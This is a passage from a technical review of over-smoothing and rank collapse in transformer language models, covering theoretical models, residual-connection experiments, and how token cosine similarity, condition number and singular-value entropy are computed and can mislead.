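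Wu and colleagues generalised this example to longer texts. For suitable weights, causal attention with normalisation has stationary arrangements of tokens, which further layers leave unchanged, at every rank from 1 to the maximum. A substantial set of starting texts never collapses to rank 1. But in simulations, only a small range of starting positions led to any particular arrangement, so this is stronger evidence that models can avoid collapse than that they usually do.

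They also measured BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT as complete trained models. In all four, the tokens became more similar in direction with depth, but the token matrix kept its full rank, so complete rank collapse does not describe these models.

### Clusters before collapse

Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues (2023), in *A mathematical perspective on Transformers*, treat tokens as particles moving on a sphere, with depth as time. In their simplest model, the query, key and value matrices are all the identity, and token $x_i$ moves according to

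$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = P_i\left(\frac{\sum_j e^{\beta x_i \cdot x_j}\,x_j}{\sum_j e^{\beta x_i \cdot x_j}}\right)$$

The expression in brackets is an attention-weighted average, and a larger $\beta$ (unrelated to the weight limit in the earlier theorem) makes the attention sharper. $P_i$ removes the part of the movement that would change the length of the token's vector, as normalisation does. So each token is drawn towards the others, most strongly towards those closest to it.

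In simulations, the tokens quickly form a few clusters, which then merge in pairs much more slowly. In three or more dimensions, the tokens eventually converge to a single point from almost every starting arrangement. A model with a limited number of layers may stop while several clusters remain, so its tokens can remain distinct in practice even though they would eventually collapse in theory.

Geshkovski and colleagues looked for clustering in ALBERT XLarge v2, which resembles their model because it uses the same weights in every layer. When they ran a Wikipedia paragraph through it, the number of token pairs with cosines near 1 increased through the layers, up to the 24th and last. Running the repeated layer 48 times strengthened the effect. One paragraph is little evidence about texts in general, and 48 layers is twice the depth at which the model was trained.

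### Over-smoothing is not inevitable

The particles attract one another because their value matrix is the identity. Reversing its sign would make them repel. Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner (2024), in *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing*, analysed how the weights determine whether tokens become alike when every layer uses the same attention matrix and has a residual connection.

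In the three-token example with a number $W$, each layer multiplies the mean by $1 + W$ and the differences between tokens by $1 + 0.25W$. For $W = 1$, these factors are 2 and 1.25, so the mean grows faster than the differences. For $W = -0.5$, they are 0.5 and 0.875. The tokens become −0.375, 0.5 and 1.375, and their spread relative to the mean rises from 2 to 3.5. In this example, any $W$ between −1.6 and 0 makes the tokens more distinct relative to their mean.

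For vectors, the corresponding factors are $1 + \mu\alpha$, where $\mu$ is an eigenvalue of $W$ and $\alpha$ an eigenvalue of $A$. The factor with the largest absolute value dominates as depth increases. If its $\alpha$ is 1, all tokens converge to the same direction. If its $\alpha$ is the smallest eigenvalue of $A$, the tokens end up on one line through the origin, with some pointing in opposite directions. Their effective rank is then 1, but their average cosine is below 1. If several factors tie for the largest, the tokens may keep more than one dimension.

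Dovonon and colleagues therefore distinguish between tokens converging to the same vector, all cosines between tokens converging to 1, and the effective rank falling to 1. Their theory leaves out normalisation and feed-forward layers. It also assumes that every attention weight is positive, so it does not cover decoders with causal masks.

In their measurements, four image transformers trained on ImageNet became smoother with depth, although the rank of the 12-layer models stayed fairly high. A small image transformer trained on CIFAR became less smooth, and Crammed BERT, a text encoder, alternated between more and less smoothing. These results contradict the claim that every transformer over-smooths, but they provide little evidence about language models.

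### Modern decoders

Most current decoders use pre-normalisation, which normalises the input to each attention and feed-forward sublayer but leaves the token vectors in the residual connection unnormalised. Shi and colleagues attribute over-smoothing in BERT mainly to normalising after each sublayer, and their theorem doesn't cover pre-normalisation. The unnormalised vectors can also grow longer with depth, so that an update of a given size changes their direction less.

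Hofmann and Mäder (2026), in *Force without transmission*, tested how much this kind of decoder depends on its residual connections. They trained models with 12 and 24 blocks (about 9 and 11 million parameters) on educational web text. In each block, they multiplied the old tokens by $\alpha$ before adding the attention or feed-forward output. They kept $\alpha$ at 1 for the first 1,500 training steps, then lowered it gradually to 0.02 by step 3,000.

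Hofmann and Mäder measured collapse in the last block by the stable rank, which is 1 divided by the share of a text's variance along the strongest direction. It is 1 when all differences between tokens lie along one line. Healthy models had a stable rank of nearly 8, and a value below 1.5 counted as collapse. In the main study, eight of ten models settled into a collapsed state, while two recovered on their own. All ten models in a replication collapsed.

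The collapse severely harmed prediction. In the main study, the collapsed models had a loss of 7.55–7.63 nats (units of loss based on the natural logarithm), almost the same as the 7.64 nats of a model that predicts from token frequencies alone. Attention was also close to uniform. The table shows how many models regained at least half their healthy stable rank within the next 4,000 steps.

| Treatment after collapse | Main study | Replication |
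|---|---|---|
| Continued training with $\alpha = 0.02$ | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| Any of the added loss terms that reward higher rank or lower similarity | 0 of 8 | 0 of 10 |
| $\alpha$ raised gradually to 1 | 8 of 8 | 10 of 10 |
| $\alpha$ raised at once to 0.1 | 2 of 8 | 5 of 10 |
| $\alpha$ raised at once to 0.3 | 7 of 8 | 9 of 10 |
| $\alpha$ raised to 0.3 after 3,000 more steps | 1 of 8 | 0 of 10 |

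The added loss terms failed because the query and key weights, which needed to change, received almost no gradient from the prediction loss. In 17 of the 18 collapsed models, this gradient was below $10^{-6}$ in every block, compared with 0.03–0.05 in healthy models. When all tokens are nearly identical, attending to a different one hardly changes the output, so the gradient for adjusting attention is close to zero. Restoring the residual connection brought the gradient back immediately. The models that regained their rank afterward still ended with a loss 0.21–0.56 nats above that of healthy models.

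These experiments support the idea that residual connections prevent collapse, and show that even a weak one can be enough. In calibration runs, all 12-block models kept their rank at $\alpha = 0.03$, although some 24-block models lost it. With the residual connection intact, no model collapsed in 24 runs with very strong weight decay or unusually large initial weights. A 200-step burst at 16 times the normal learning rate lowered the rank of eight 24-block models, but all eight regained it without treatment. Much larger models may behave differently.

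An ordinary decoder's tokens can be very similar without collapsing in this sense, because centring removes whatever the tokens share. Masumura and Taki (2025), in *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer*, trained the 24-layer GPT-2 Medium on Wikipedia articles and found that the distribution of cosines between its tokens had a strong peak at 1 in both layer 12 and layer 24. This could be anisotropy rather than over-smoothing, as Ethayarajh's comparison with random words suggested for GPT-2.

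Masumura and Taki then blended each layer's attention scores with those from earlier layers and changed the weighting of the residual connection. This made the tokens much less similar and lowered perplexity from 20.85 to 19.61. In small Llama-style models trained on three datasets, the same change lowered perplexity by only 0.20 to 0.39. The change alters both the attention scores and the residual connection, so these results don't establish that lower token similarity caused the improvement.

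Some mixing is necessary, because a token that receives no information from the others can't reflect its context. In *The Devil is in the Spectrum*, Tao, Cheng and colleagues (2026) describe a trade-off between mixing tokens and preserving their differences. They measure both using the singular values $\sigma_i$ of the matrix that mixes the tokens in a layer, scaled so that the largest is 1. The gap $1 - \sigma_2$ measures mixing, and $\sum_i \sigma_i^2$ measures how many directions the mixing preserves. In the three-token example, attention alone has a gap of 0.75 and a sum of 1.125. Adding the residual connection halves the gap to 0.375 and raises the sum to 1.78.

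Tao and colleagues count attention sinks, tokens that receive most of the attention from all the others, as a form of collapse. The sink is often the first token in a text. An attention matrix dominated by a sink has a low rank, but the tokens don't necessarily become alike. If the sink's value vector is short, the head adds almost nothing, and the residual connection leaves the tokens nearly unchanged.

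Their proposed remedy adds a second path to each layer that averages each token with those before it, over a window that widens in deeper layers. On a retrieval test with texts eight times as long as those in training, their model kept 83% accuracy, about 50 percentage points more than Gated Attention, a competing design. Extra averaging can therefore help a model if it carries information between distant tokens without erasing the differences between nearby ones.

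## What does token-wise cosine similarity show about over-smoothing?

The cosine similarities between GPT-2 Medium's tokens peak at 1, which could reflect over-smoothing or just embeddings that all lie in a narrow cone. Studies of over-smoothing usually report the mean cosine similarity between tokens within a text, called token similarity. Few compare it with the average for tokens from different texts, so many published figures mix the two effects.

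### What the formula measures

For a text of $m$ tokens, with contextual embeddings $x_1, \dots, x_m$ at some layer, token similarity is

$$\text{TokSim} = \frac{1}{m(m-1)}\sum_{i \ne j} \frac{x_i \cdot x_j}{\|x_i\|\,\|x_j\|}$$

Three unit vectors in a plane, at 0°, 10° and 20°, have a mean pairwise cosine similarity of 0.970. Two pairs are 10° apart, each with a cosine of 0.985, and one pair is 20° apart, with a cosine of 0.940.

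Let $\bar u$ be the mean of the embeddings after each is scaled to length 1. Solving the earlier identity for the average cosine gives

$$\text{TokSim} = \frac{m\|\bar u\|^2 - 1}{m-1}$$

In the example, $\|\bar u\|^2$ is 0.980, and (3 × 0.980 − 1)/2 is again 0.970. The lowest possible value is $-1/(m-1)$, reached when the unit vectors sum to zero. This is −1 for two tokens, −0.5 for three and −0.01 for 101, so only very short texts can score well below zero.

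So for a text of a given length, token similarity depends only on how strongly the tokens share one direction. Suppose four tokens all lie 45° from a vertical axis. They might be evenly spaced around it, or two might coincide on one side and two on the opposite side. In both cases $\|\bar u\|^2$ is 0.5 and token similarity is 0.33, although the second text has only two distinguishable tokens. Token similarity can therefore miss the clustering that Geshkovski and colleagues predict.

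Some papers average over all $m^2$ pairs, including each token with itself, which gives $\|\bar u\|^2$. Others report $\|\bar u\|$, known as the resultant length. The choice matters most in short texts.

| Tokens | Token similarity | Average over all $m^2$ pairs | Resultant length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 1,000 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

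### Subtracting the average cosine between texts

A high token similarity can come from anisotropy rather than over-smoothing. If random tokens from different texts have an average cosine of 0.95, then anisotropy accounts for nearly all of a token similarity of 0.97, and tokens from the same text are only 0.02 more similar than random ones. A token similarity of 0.60 against an average cosine of 0.10 is stronger evidence of over-smoothing, because the difference is 0.50.

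The subtraction has an exact meaning for long texts. Each text has its own mean unit vector $\bar u$, and its token similarity is about $\|\bar u\|^2$. Let $\mu$ be the mean of these vectors over all texts. Then

$$\text{average of } \|\bar u\|^2 = \|\mu\|^2 + \text{average of } \|\bar u - \mu\|^2$$

The first term on the right is the average cosine between texts. The second is the average squared distance of a text's mean from the overall mean. In the example, the component common to all texts accounts for 0.95 of a token's squared length, the component specific to its text for 0.02, and the token's own component for 0.03.

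Normalising the difference of 0.02 as described earlier, by dividing it by 1 minus the baseline (0.05), gives 0.4, so the text's tokens share a fair part of the little that can still vary under anisotropy. The same normalisation turns the difference of 0.50 into 0.56, so the two cases are closer than the raw differences suggest.

Subtracting the average cosine from token similarity fails if every token of every text collapses to the same vector. Both values are then 1 and their difference is 0, even though all tokens are identical. The collapsed decoders that Hofmann and Mäder trained may have been close to this state, since they predicted little more than token frequencies. A paper should therefore report token similarity and the average cosine as well as their difference.

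In real models, the baseline similarity between random pairs can be high enough to reverse a conclusion drawn from token similarity. *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* reports that the average cosine of random pairs in each model's most isotropic layer was 0.74 for CodeLlama, 0.84 for Qwen2.5-Coder and 0.94 for StarEncoder. A token similarity of 0.90 within a text would therefore be higher than the baseline in CodeLlama but lower than the baseline in StarEncoder.

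Feng and colleagues measured the cosine similarity between words in the same sentence and between random words in their Llama models. The similarity within sentences rose with depth in the model with two-way attention and in the one that also had supervised contrastive training. They concluded that the words of a sentence converge. But the similarity between random words also rose towards the last layers of these models, so anisotropy may explain at least part of the rise within sentences.

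A baseline must also use the same statistic as the measurement. Ethayarajh compares the cosines between words and their sentence's mean with a baseline of cosines between pairs of random words. Even if the words in a 20-word sentence are exactly as alike as random words, this mismatch produces a difference of more than 0.20 for any baseline between 0 and 0.5. The reported excess of over 0.20 in BERT and ELMo is therefore weak evidence that words in a sentence are more alike than random ones.

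Subtracting a text's own mean from its token vectors removes the component that over-smoothing creates. *Mechanisms of Non-Monotonic Scaling in Vision Transformers* (2025) does this for image patches, which play the role of tokens, to remove the high baseline similarity that anisotropy causes. The centred vectors sum to zero, so if they had equal lengths, their average similarity would be $-1/(m-1)$ for $m$ patches, or −0.005 for 200, however alike the patches were before. Any pattern across layers in this corrected score must come from differences in the lengths of the centred vectors. Subtracting a mean taken over many texts or images avoids this problem.

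### Which tokens, and how many

The first token of a text is often unlike the rest. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (2026) found that, when placed first, 31,887 of the 32,000 vocabulary items in Llama 2 7B produced massive activations, which are extremely large values in a few coordinates. A decoder's first token can attend only to itself, so attention applies the same linear map to it in every prompt and pushes it towards the same direction. Full stops and newlines can be affected similarly, because some heads make them attend mostly to themselves.

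If the first of $m$ tokens is perpendicular to the rest, and the rest have a pairwise similarity of $s$, including the first token lowers the average similarity from $s$ to $s(m-2)/m$. With $s = 0.9$, the average is 0.72 for ten tokens and 0.88 for a hundred. The same model can therefore appear smoother on long texts just because one unusual token has less weight in the average.

The first token can also make token similarity rise with depth, even if the other tokens come no closer together. In *OrthoRank*, Shin, Oh and Oh (2025) measured the first token's cosine similarity with the next ten tokens in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, using the normalised vectors that enter each attention layer. The similarity dropped sharply once the first token became an attention sink, after layer 4 in Llama and layer 2 in Mistral, and then tended to rise through the remaining layers. The first token hardly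 changed direction, so the others were turning towards it. Cosine similarities among the other tokens showed no consistent trend. In a ten-token text, a fifth of all pairs include the first token, which is enough for this effect to raise the overall token similarity.

A long first vector might also explain why GPT-2's similarity within sentences was lower than expected in Ethayarajh's results. With a baseline of 0.6, the word vectors in a 20-word sentence should have an average cosine similarity of about 0.79 with their mean if they are equally long, even if they are no more alike than those of random words. GPT-2 scored close to the baseline instead. A first vector 13 times as long as the others and perpendicular to them would shift the mean towards it and lower the average to 0.6. Ethayarajh didn't test this explanation, but the possibility makes the result weaker evidence that GPT-2 doesn't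 over-smooth.

Padding can have the opposite effect. Software often fills short texts with dummy tokens to process texts of different lengths together. Suppose a ten-token sentence has an average similarity of 0.3 and receives 22 padding tokens, which are identical to one another and perpendicular to the real tokens. The average over all pairs of the 32 tokens is 0.49, mostly because of the pairs of padding tokens.

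Repeated words also raise token-wise cosine similarity, since two occurrences of "the" start from the same input embedding. A baseline sampled from word occurrences, like Ethayarajh's, includes some of these repeats, far more than one that draws each vocabulary item equally often. It still doesn't account for words that a particular text repeats more than a random sample does, such as "whale" in a text about whales.

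Text length is hard to separate from content. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) studied whole-text embeddings rather than tokens, and found that joining consecutive or random passages concentrated the embeddings much more than lengthening a text with little change of topic did. Length can also distort comparisons between kinds of text. In *Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages*, the similarity of code to English closely followed each programming language's average code length, with rank correlations as strong as 0.88 in CodeLlama and 0.96 in Qwen2.5-Coder. Comparisons of token similarity should therefore use texts of similar length and, where possible, similar subject.

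### The first measurements on BERT and its relatives

Shi and colleagues took the measure from work on image transformers and applied it to language models. They fine-tuned 12-layer versions of BERT, RoBERTa and ALBERT on SQuAD, a question-answering dataset, and then gave them Wikipedia biographies. The input embeddings were clearly different, but in the last layer the average token similarity was above 0.9 in both ALBERT and RoBERTa.

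These figures have no baseline subtracted, so they don't separate over-smoothing from anisotropy. Fine-tuning may also have raised them. A model trained on SQuAD uses its last layer to mark where an answer starts and ends, but a biography without a question has no answer to mark. Many token embeddings could therefore be similar even if the pretrained model's are not.

Shi and colleagues also compared token similarity with error rate at each layer of an ALBERT model trained to recognise paraphrases. A layer's error rate was that of a classifier that used the layer as its final output. Layer 10 had both the lowest similarity and the lowest error rate, and both rose in layers 11 and 12. They concluded that over-smoothing explains "over-thinking", in which a model's later layers give worse answers than its earlier ones.

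This is suggestive, but it comes from one model on one task. Both quantities vary with depth, and later layers differ from earlier ones in many other ways. A minimum at layer 10 also means similarity didn't rise steadily through the network, as it would under simple repeated averaging.

In another test, a 24-layer BERT did no better than the 12-layer version, which Shi and colleagues again attributed to over-smoothing. They then combined the outputs of all layers, with weights chosen separately for each token. This made the final tokens less alike and raised BERT's average score on GLUE from 83.8 to 85.1. Mixing in earlier layers, where tokens are more distinct, lowers similarity almost automatically. It also gives the classifier information that the last layer may have lost, so the higher score may not come from the lower similarity.

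### Similarity between neighbouring layers

Chen and colleagues use "over-smoothing" for a second quantity as well. If $s_i$ is a sentence's vector at layer $i$, their inter-layer similarity is

$$\frac{s_i \cdot s_{i+1}}{\|s_i\|\,\|s_{i+1}\|}$$

Inter-layer similarity compares a token's embedding before and after a layer, so by itself it doesn't show whether different tokens resemble one another. It is 1 for a layer that leaves every token unchanged, however distinct the tokens are. If a layer instead rotates every token by 90°, inter-layer similarity is 0, but the similarity between tokens stays the same.

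Chen and colleagues measured token similarity and inter-layer similarity in SimCSE, a version of BERT trained to give sentences with similar meanings similar vectors. On a sentence-similarity benchmark, inter-layer similarity was mostly above 0.9. Token similarity was low in the first few layers and above 0.9 in the last. When they removed the last two layers, SimCSE's correlation with human judgements fell from 76.85 to 70.45, on a scale where 100 is perfect. This suggests that deeper layers do add useful knowledge, although Chen and colleagues took the high inter-layer similarity as a sign that these layers add little that is new.

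High similarity between layers is unsurprising in a model with residual connections, because each layer adds an update to the old vector. An update perpendicular to that vector and almost half as long still leaves a cosine of 0.9. After 11 updates of this relative length, each perpendicular to everything before it, the cosine between the first and last vectors is $0.9^{11}$, or 0.31. Shin and colleagues saw this kind of accumulation in Llama-2-13B and Mistral-7B, where an ordinary token's vectors were similar in neighbouring layers but not in distant ones.

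SimCSE's high token similarity probably does reflect likeness within sentences, because its training pushes the vectors of different sentences apart. That likeness may even be useful. Many encoders represent a text by the average of its token vectors, which discards how the tokens spread around that average. Hara, Kurita and colleagues (2026), in *Why Mean Pooling Works*, tested how much this matters. For two texts, they computed

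$$(1 - d_\mu)\,d_\Sigma$$

where $d_\mu$ measures the distance between the texts' average vectors and $d_\Sigma$ the difference in how their tokens spread, both on a scale from 0 to 1. A high score means that averaging makes two differently spread texts look the same.

Across 499,500 pairs of Wikipedia texts, the mean score was 0.396 for BERT, 0.193 for a SimCSE version of it, and 0.029 for E5 and 0.018 for GTE, two other sentence encoders built on BERT. Seven of the eight sentence encoders tested scored lower than the models they started from. Hara and colleagues attribute the lower scores to tokens lying close together within each text, and report that encoders that lose less in averaging tend to perform better. Averaging a text's tokens loses almost nothing if they nearly coincide. High token similarity harms an encoder that averages its tokens only if it removes information that the average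 vector needs, whereas a model that labels or predicts individual tokens needs them to stay distinct.

Token similarity can also be much lower in a modern decoder. Zhang and colleagues measured a token similarity of 0.42 on the same sentence-similarity benchmark, using Mistral-7B without further training. In another study of a Mistral model, the last tokens of different prompts had an average cosine similarity of about 0.2, so anisotropy might account for roughly half of the 0.42. The two studies used different texts and tokens, so this is only a rough estimate.

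### Embedding condensation and model size

Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) report in *Dispersion Loss Counteracts Embedding Condensation and Improves Generalization in Small Language Models* that tokens become more alike with depth in small models than in large ones, an effect they call embedding condensation. They ran 100 Wikipedia passages through models from the GPT-2, Qwen and Bloom families and, at each layer, averaged the cosine similarity over all $m^2$ token pairs in each passage.

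In the smallest GPT-2, nearly all cosine similarities between tokens approached 1 in the deeper layers. Qwen3-0.6B showed the same tendency less strongly. In GPT-2 XL and Qwen3-32B, the similarities stayed moderate or fell gradually after an early rise. The trends were the same for medical questions, film reviews and a question-answering dataset.

The study mainly reports rank correlations between a layer's average cosine similarity and its position in the network. These show whether similarity rises with depth, but not how high it is. A model whose similarity rises steadily from 0.10 to 0.20 scores +1, the strongest possible condensation, while one whose similarity falls steadily from 0.99 to 0.95 scores −1. Larger models also do better on the plain average over the last few layers, but by a smaller margin.

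Liu and colleagues did not subtract the average cosine between texts. This matters most for the smallest GPT-2, their clearest case, because the average cosine between texts in its last layer is also almost 1. Anisotropy could therefore account for almost all of the collapse they observed there. Their results support a link between model size and token alignment, but don't establish that smaller models over-smooth more.

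Larger models also have embeddings with more dimensions, and random directions are closer to perpendicular in higher dimensions. Liu and colleagues estimate how much this could lower cosine similarity by extending GPT-2's 768 coordinates to the 1,600 of GPT-2 XL with random values. They calculate that cosines between unit vectors would shrink more than 800-fold, but this figure depends on adding coordinates far larger than the original ones. If the new coordinates are about as large as the old, cosines shrink only to 768/1,600, or 48%, of their previous value.

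Their controlled experiment removes this difference. They trained four GPT-2-like models on a billion tokens each, varying the width of the feed-forward part and keeping the number of layers, embedding dimension and data the same. The wider models condensed less. This is better evidence than the comparison of published models, and it fits Dong and colleagues' argument that feed-forward parts can slow collapse.

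However, the four models may have been far from fully trained. Their learning rate was $10^{-5}$, a fifth of the rate Liu and colleagues used to continue training the pretrained GPT-2. Their batch size also implies that they trained for only about 1,900 steps. A wider model might condense less because it moved further from its random initialization in those steps.

Condensation is strongest at initialisation. In checkpoints of OLMo-3 7B, similarity initially rose strongly with depth, but this correlation weakened during pretraining and eventually became negative, so similarity tended to fall with depth in the finished model. This doesn't contradict the account in which training pushes rare tokens' output embeddings together, because that account concerns a different table of vectors. Li, Tong and colleagues found that an untrained network can also pull unrelated texts towards one direction,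 so the initial rise again needs to be compared with a baseline.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether distillation, in which a small model learns from a larger one's outputs, gives the small model better-spread token vectors. They compared Qwen2.5 models with versions distilled from DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and found nearly the same condensation in both. They explain that distillation trains a model to match its teacher's predicted probabilities but doesn't constrain its internal vectors.

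This null result covers only distillation by fine-tuning. DeepSeek made its distilled Qwen models by fine-tuning already trained models on text written by DeepSeek-R1, rather than by training new models to match R1's probabilities. Fairly short fine-tuning may change the geometry little, whatever the teacher is like. Distillation from the start of pretraining could have a different effect.

### Token homogenisation and position

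Yusupov, Maksimov and colleagues (2025), in *Token Homogenization under Positional Bias*, ask whether tokens become more alike when important words are in the positions a model attends to most. They describe the process mathematically by splitting attention into a part that depends on content and a part that always goes to the first token. If the second part dominates in every layer, repeated averaging pulls all tokens towards the first one. Their derivation leaves out residual connections, which they acknowledge prevent complete collapse.

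To test the idea, they took 1,000 film reviews and had one language model choose the key phrase in each. A second model rewrote each review twice, once with that phrase at the beginning and once at the end. They ran all three versions through Llama-3 8B, Gemma 7B and Qwen-2.5 7B. The rewritten reviews had higher resultant length in nearly all layers and lower effective rank, both signs that their tokens were more similar.

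Yusupov and colleagues interpret this as a link between positional bias and homogenisation. But when they measured attention, they found the bias mostly at the first token, and by their account a key phrase elsewhere should slow homogenisation. Yet moving the phrase to the end had the same kind of effect as moving it to the beginning. A simpler explanation is that rewriting the text caused the effect, and they accept that it might have.

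The rewritten reviews differed from the originals in more than word order. Llama's perplexity was 15.9 on the originals, 17.8 with the key phrase first and 19.2 with it last. In the one printed example, the original has 107 words and the rewritten versions have 95 and 78. At these sizes, shortening a review would by itself hardly change the resultant length, but it can lower the effective rank, which can't exceed the number of tokens. Rewriting each review at the same length without moving its key phrase would provide the missing control.

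## What do condition number and singular-value entropy say about a spectrum?

Token similarity depends only on how strongly a text's tokens share one direction. The singular values of the token matrix also describe how far the tokens extend in every other direction. The condition number and singular-value entropy each reduce the singular values to one number. Papers compute these numbers in several ways, and the choice of method can change the effective rank of the same four tokens from 2.7 to 1.4.

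### The two measures and their ranges

An $m \times d$ token matrix has $Q = \min(m, d)$ singular values, $\sigma_1 \ge \dots \ge \sigma_Q$. The condition number is

$$\kappa = \frac{\sigma_1}{\sigma_Q}$$

The condition number $\kappa$ is 1 for a perfectly even spectrum. It has no upper limit, and it is infinite if the smallest singular value is zero. Numerical analysts use it to bound errors. If a computer solves $y = Ax$ for $x$, an error of 1% in $y$ can change $x$ by up to $\kappa$%.

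For the entropy, the singular values are first turned into shares that sum to 1:

$$p_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad H = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

The entropy $H$ is 0 if only one singular value is nonzero and $\ln Q$ if all $Q$ are equal. The effective rank, $e^H$, therefore ranges from 1 to $Q$. Del Giudice (2020) interprets such measures as the number of perpendicular dimensions with equal variance that would be equivalent to the data.

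*The Effective Rank* (Roy and Vetterli, 2007) introduced this quantity for signal processing. Some problems there require adjusting a parameter until a matrix loses rank, but rank is a whole number, so gradient methods can't minimise it. Engineers instead minimised the smallest singular value, which is also the denominator of the condition number. The paper objected that this value is very sensitive to noise and leaves out the rest of the spectrum. It tested both measures on locating sources of diffusion from a few measurements, and minimising either one found the right parameter in clean data. With slight noise, the effective rank still had a clear minimum near the answer, while the smallest singular value was almost no help in finding it.

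Condition number and singular-value entropy depend only on ratios between singular values, so multiplying the whole matrix by a constant changes neither. Rotating all the token vectors together about the origin also leaves both unchanged. Lengthening a single token vector usually changes both.

The effective rank never exceeds the true rank, and Roy and Vetterli proved that the two are equal exactly when all nonzero singular values are equal. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Hallucination Detection with Effective Rank-Based Uncertainty*, give a narrower condition for equality, that either the rank is 1 or the vectors are perpendicular and equally long. This condition is too strict. Three unit vectors in a plane, 120° apart, are not perpendicular, but both of their singular values are $\sqrt{1.5}$, so their rank and effective rank are both 2.

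### Four equally similar tokens

Suppose a text has four tokens of length 1, and every pair has the same cosine $c$. The matrix of their dot products, $XX^\top$, has 1 on the diagonal and $c$ everywhere else, and its eigenvalues are the squared singular values of $X$. It multiplies the vector (1, 1, 1, 1) by $1 + 3c$. It multiplies any vector whose entries sum to zero, such as (1, −1, 0, 0), by $1 - c$, and there are three independent vectors of this kind. The singular values are therefore

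$$\sqrt{1+3c}, \quad \sqrt{1-c}, \quad \sqrt{1-c}, \quad \sqrt{1-c}$$

The first belongs to the direction the tokens share and the other three to their differences.

| Cosine $c$ | Condition number | Entropy | Effective rank | Entropy, squared values | Effective rank, squared values |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1.386 | 4 | 1.386 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2.24 | 1.312 | 3.71 | 1.074 | 2.93 |
| 0.9 | 6.08 | 0.997 | 2.71 | 0.349 | 1.42 |
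| 0.99 | 19.9 | 0.532 | 1.70 | 0.052 | 1.05 |

At $c = 0.9$, the largest singular value is 1.92 and the other three are each 0.316, so the condition number is 6.08. The largest makes up 0.67 of their sum and each of the others 0.11, which gives an entropy of 0.997. At $c = 1$, the tokens coincide, so the condition number is infinite and the entropy is 0.

### Squared or unsquared singular values

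The last two columns of the table use shares of the squared singular values, $\sigma_k^2/\sum_j \sigma_j^2$. Squaring gives the largest value more weight. At $c = 0.9$, its share rises from 0.67 to 0.925, and the effective rank falls from 2.7, which would suggest moderate variety, to 1.4, which would suggest that the four tokens have nearly collapsed. The condition number also depends on this choice, rising from 6.08 to 37 when the singular values are squared.

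Papers commonly compute the entropy from either unsquared or squared singular values. Wang and colleagues use unsquared values, as does *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (2025). *Layer-wise dynamic rank for compressing large language models* (2025) squares the singular values of weight matrices to decide how far to compress each layer. Jha and Reagen (2026), in *NerVE*, use the eigenvalues of a covariance matrix, which is equivalent to using the squared singular values of the centred data because the two are proportional.

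A paper's terminology often doesn't reveal whether it uses singular values or their squares. Zhang and colleagues report a condition number of 7.23 and a "singular value entropy" of 1.687 for Mistral-7B, but their entropy formula squares the singular values. That entropy corresponds to an effective rank of about 5.4, and the unsquared version would be higher. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), which studies how varied language models' answers are, credits Roy and Vetterli for its effective rank but computes it from covariance eigenvalues.

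The original definition uses unsquared singular values, but Roy and Vetterli's justification for it fits the squared version better for a cloud of tokens. They consider a $Q$-dimensional random vector with variance $\sigma_k$ along direction $k$, take $R$ independent copies, and form every product that uses one component from each copy. There are $Q^R$ products, but for large $R$ an accurate approximation needs only about $(e^H)^R$ components, so $e^H$ is the average number of dimensions per vector that matter. The variance of a centred token cloud along direction $k$ is proportional to $\sigma_k^2$, not $\sigma_k$, so applying the theorem to the cloud gives the squared version.

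Even their worked example can give two effective ranks, depending on which matrix is used. The example is a 4 × 4 matrix of correlations among variables arranged in a ring, with correlation $\rho$ between neighbours and $\rho^2$ between opposite variables. At $\rho = 0.9$, this matrix has an effective rank of 1.49. If its entries were the cosines between four unit-length token vectors, the token matrix would have an effective rank of 2.62.

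Some papers use related formulas or give the name "effective rank" to a different one. The participation ratio, which Jha and Reagen report alongside the entropy, is 1 divided by the sum of the squared shares. *The Geometry of Ignorance* (2026) defines effective rank as 1 divided by the largest share, the formula that Hofmann and Mäder called stable rank. The paper proves that this value lies between the square root of the participation ratio and the participation ratio. All four formulas below give 4 for four perpendicular tokens and 1 for four identical ones.

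| Formula | Value for four tokens at $c = 0.9$ |
|---|---|
| Exponential of the entropy, unsquared shares | 2.71 |
| Exponential of the entropy, squared shares | 1.42 |
| Participation ratio, squared shares | 1.17 |
| 1 divided by the largest squared share | 1.08 |

An effective rank is therefore hard to interpret without its formula. Interpreting an entropy also requires knowing the base of its logarithm, because the maximum for four tokens is 1.386 with natural logarithms and 2 with base 2.

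### One text, many texts or a vocabulary

What condition number and singular-value entropy measure depends on which embeddings form the rows of the matrix. If the rows are tokens from a single text, the spectrum, like token similarity, can't separate over-smoothing from anisotropy. A matrix of tokens from many texts is better suited to measuring anisotropy. A vocabulary table leaves out the effect of context.

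Pooling the tokens of several texts into one matrix can hide a complete collapse within each text. Suppose that within each of ten texts, all the token vectors have become identical, and that the ten resulting vectors are perpendicular and equally long. Each text has an effective rank of 1, but if all have the same number of tokens, the pooled matrix has an effective rank of 10. Jha and Reagen pool all the tokens of a batch and discard their order. This method suits their study of feed-forward layers, but it couldn't detect this kind of over-smoothing.

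The effective rank of pooled data can't be calculated from the effective ranks of its parts. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* computes one effective rank within each model's answers, another between the models' averages and a third for all answers together. The covariance matrix of the pooled answers is the sum of a within-model part and a between-model part, but the effective ranks don't add up this way because entropy is not a linear function of the covariance matrix.

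What the rows represent also determines whether a high value is desirable. Wang and colleagues build their matrix from ten answers to the same question, using the last token's middle-layer vector from each answer. A high effective rank means the answers diverge, which they treat as a warning that the model may be making something up.

### Centring

In the four-token example, the shared direction is the direction of the mean, so centring (subtracting the mean) reduces the largest singular value to zero and leaves three equal values of $\sqrt{1-c}$. The entropy is then $\ln 3 = 1.099$ and the effective rank is 3, whether $c$ is 0 or 0.99, so neither indicates how similar the tokens were. The condition number is infinite because one singular value is zero, or 1 if the software drops the zero.

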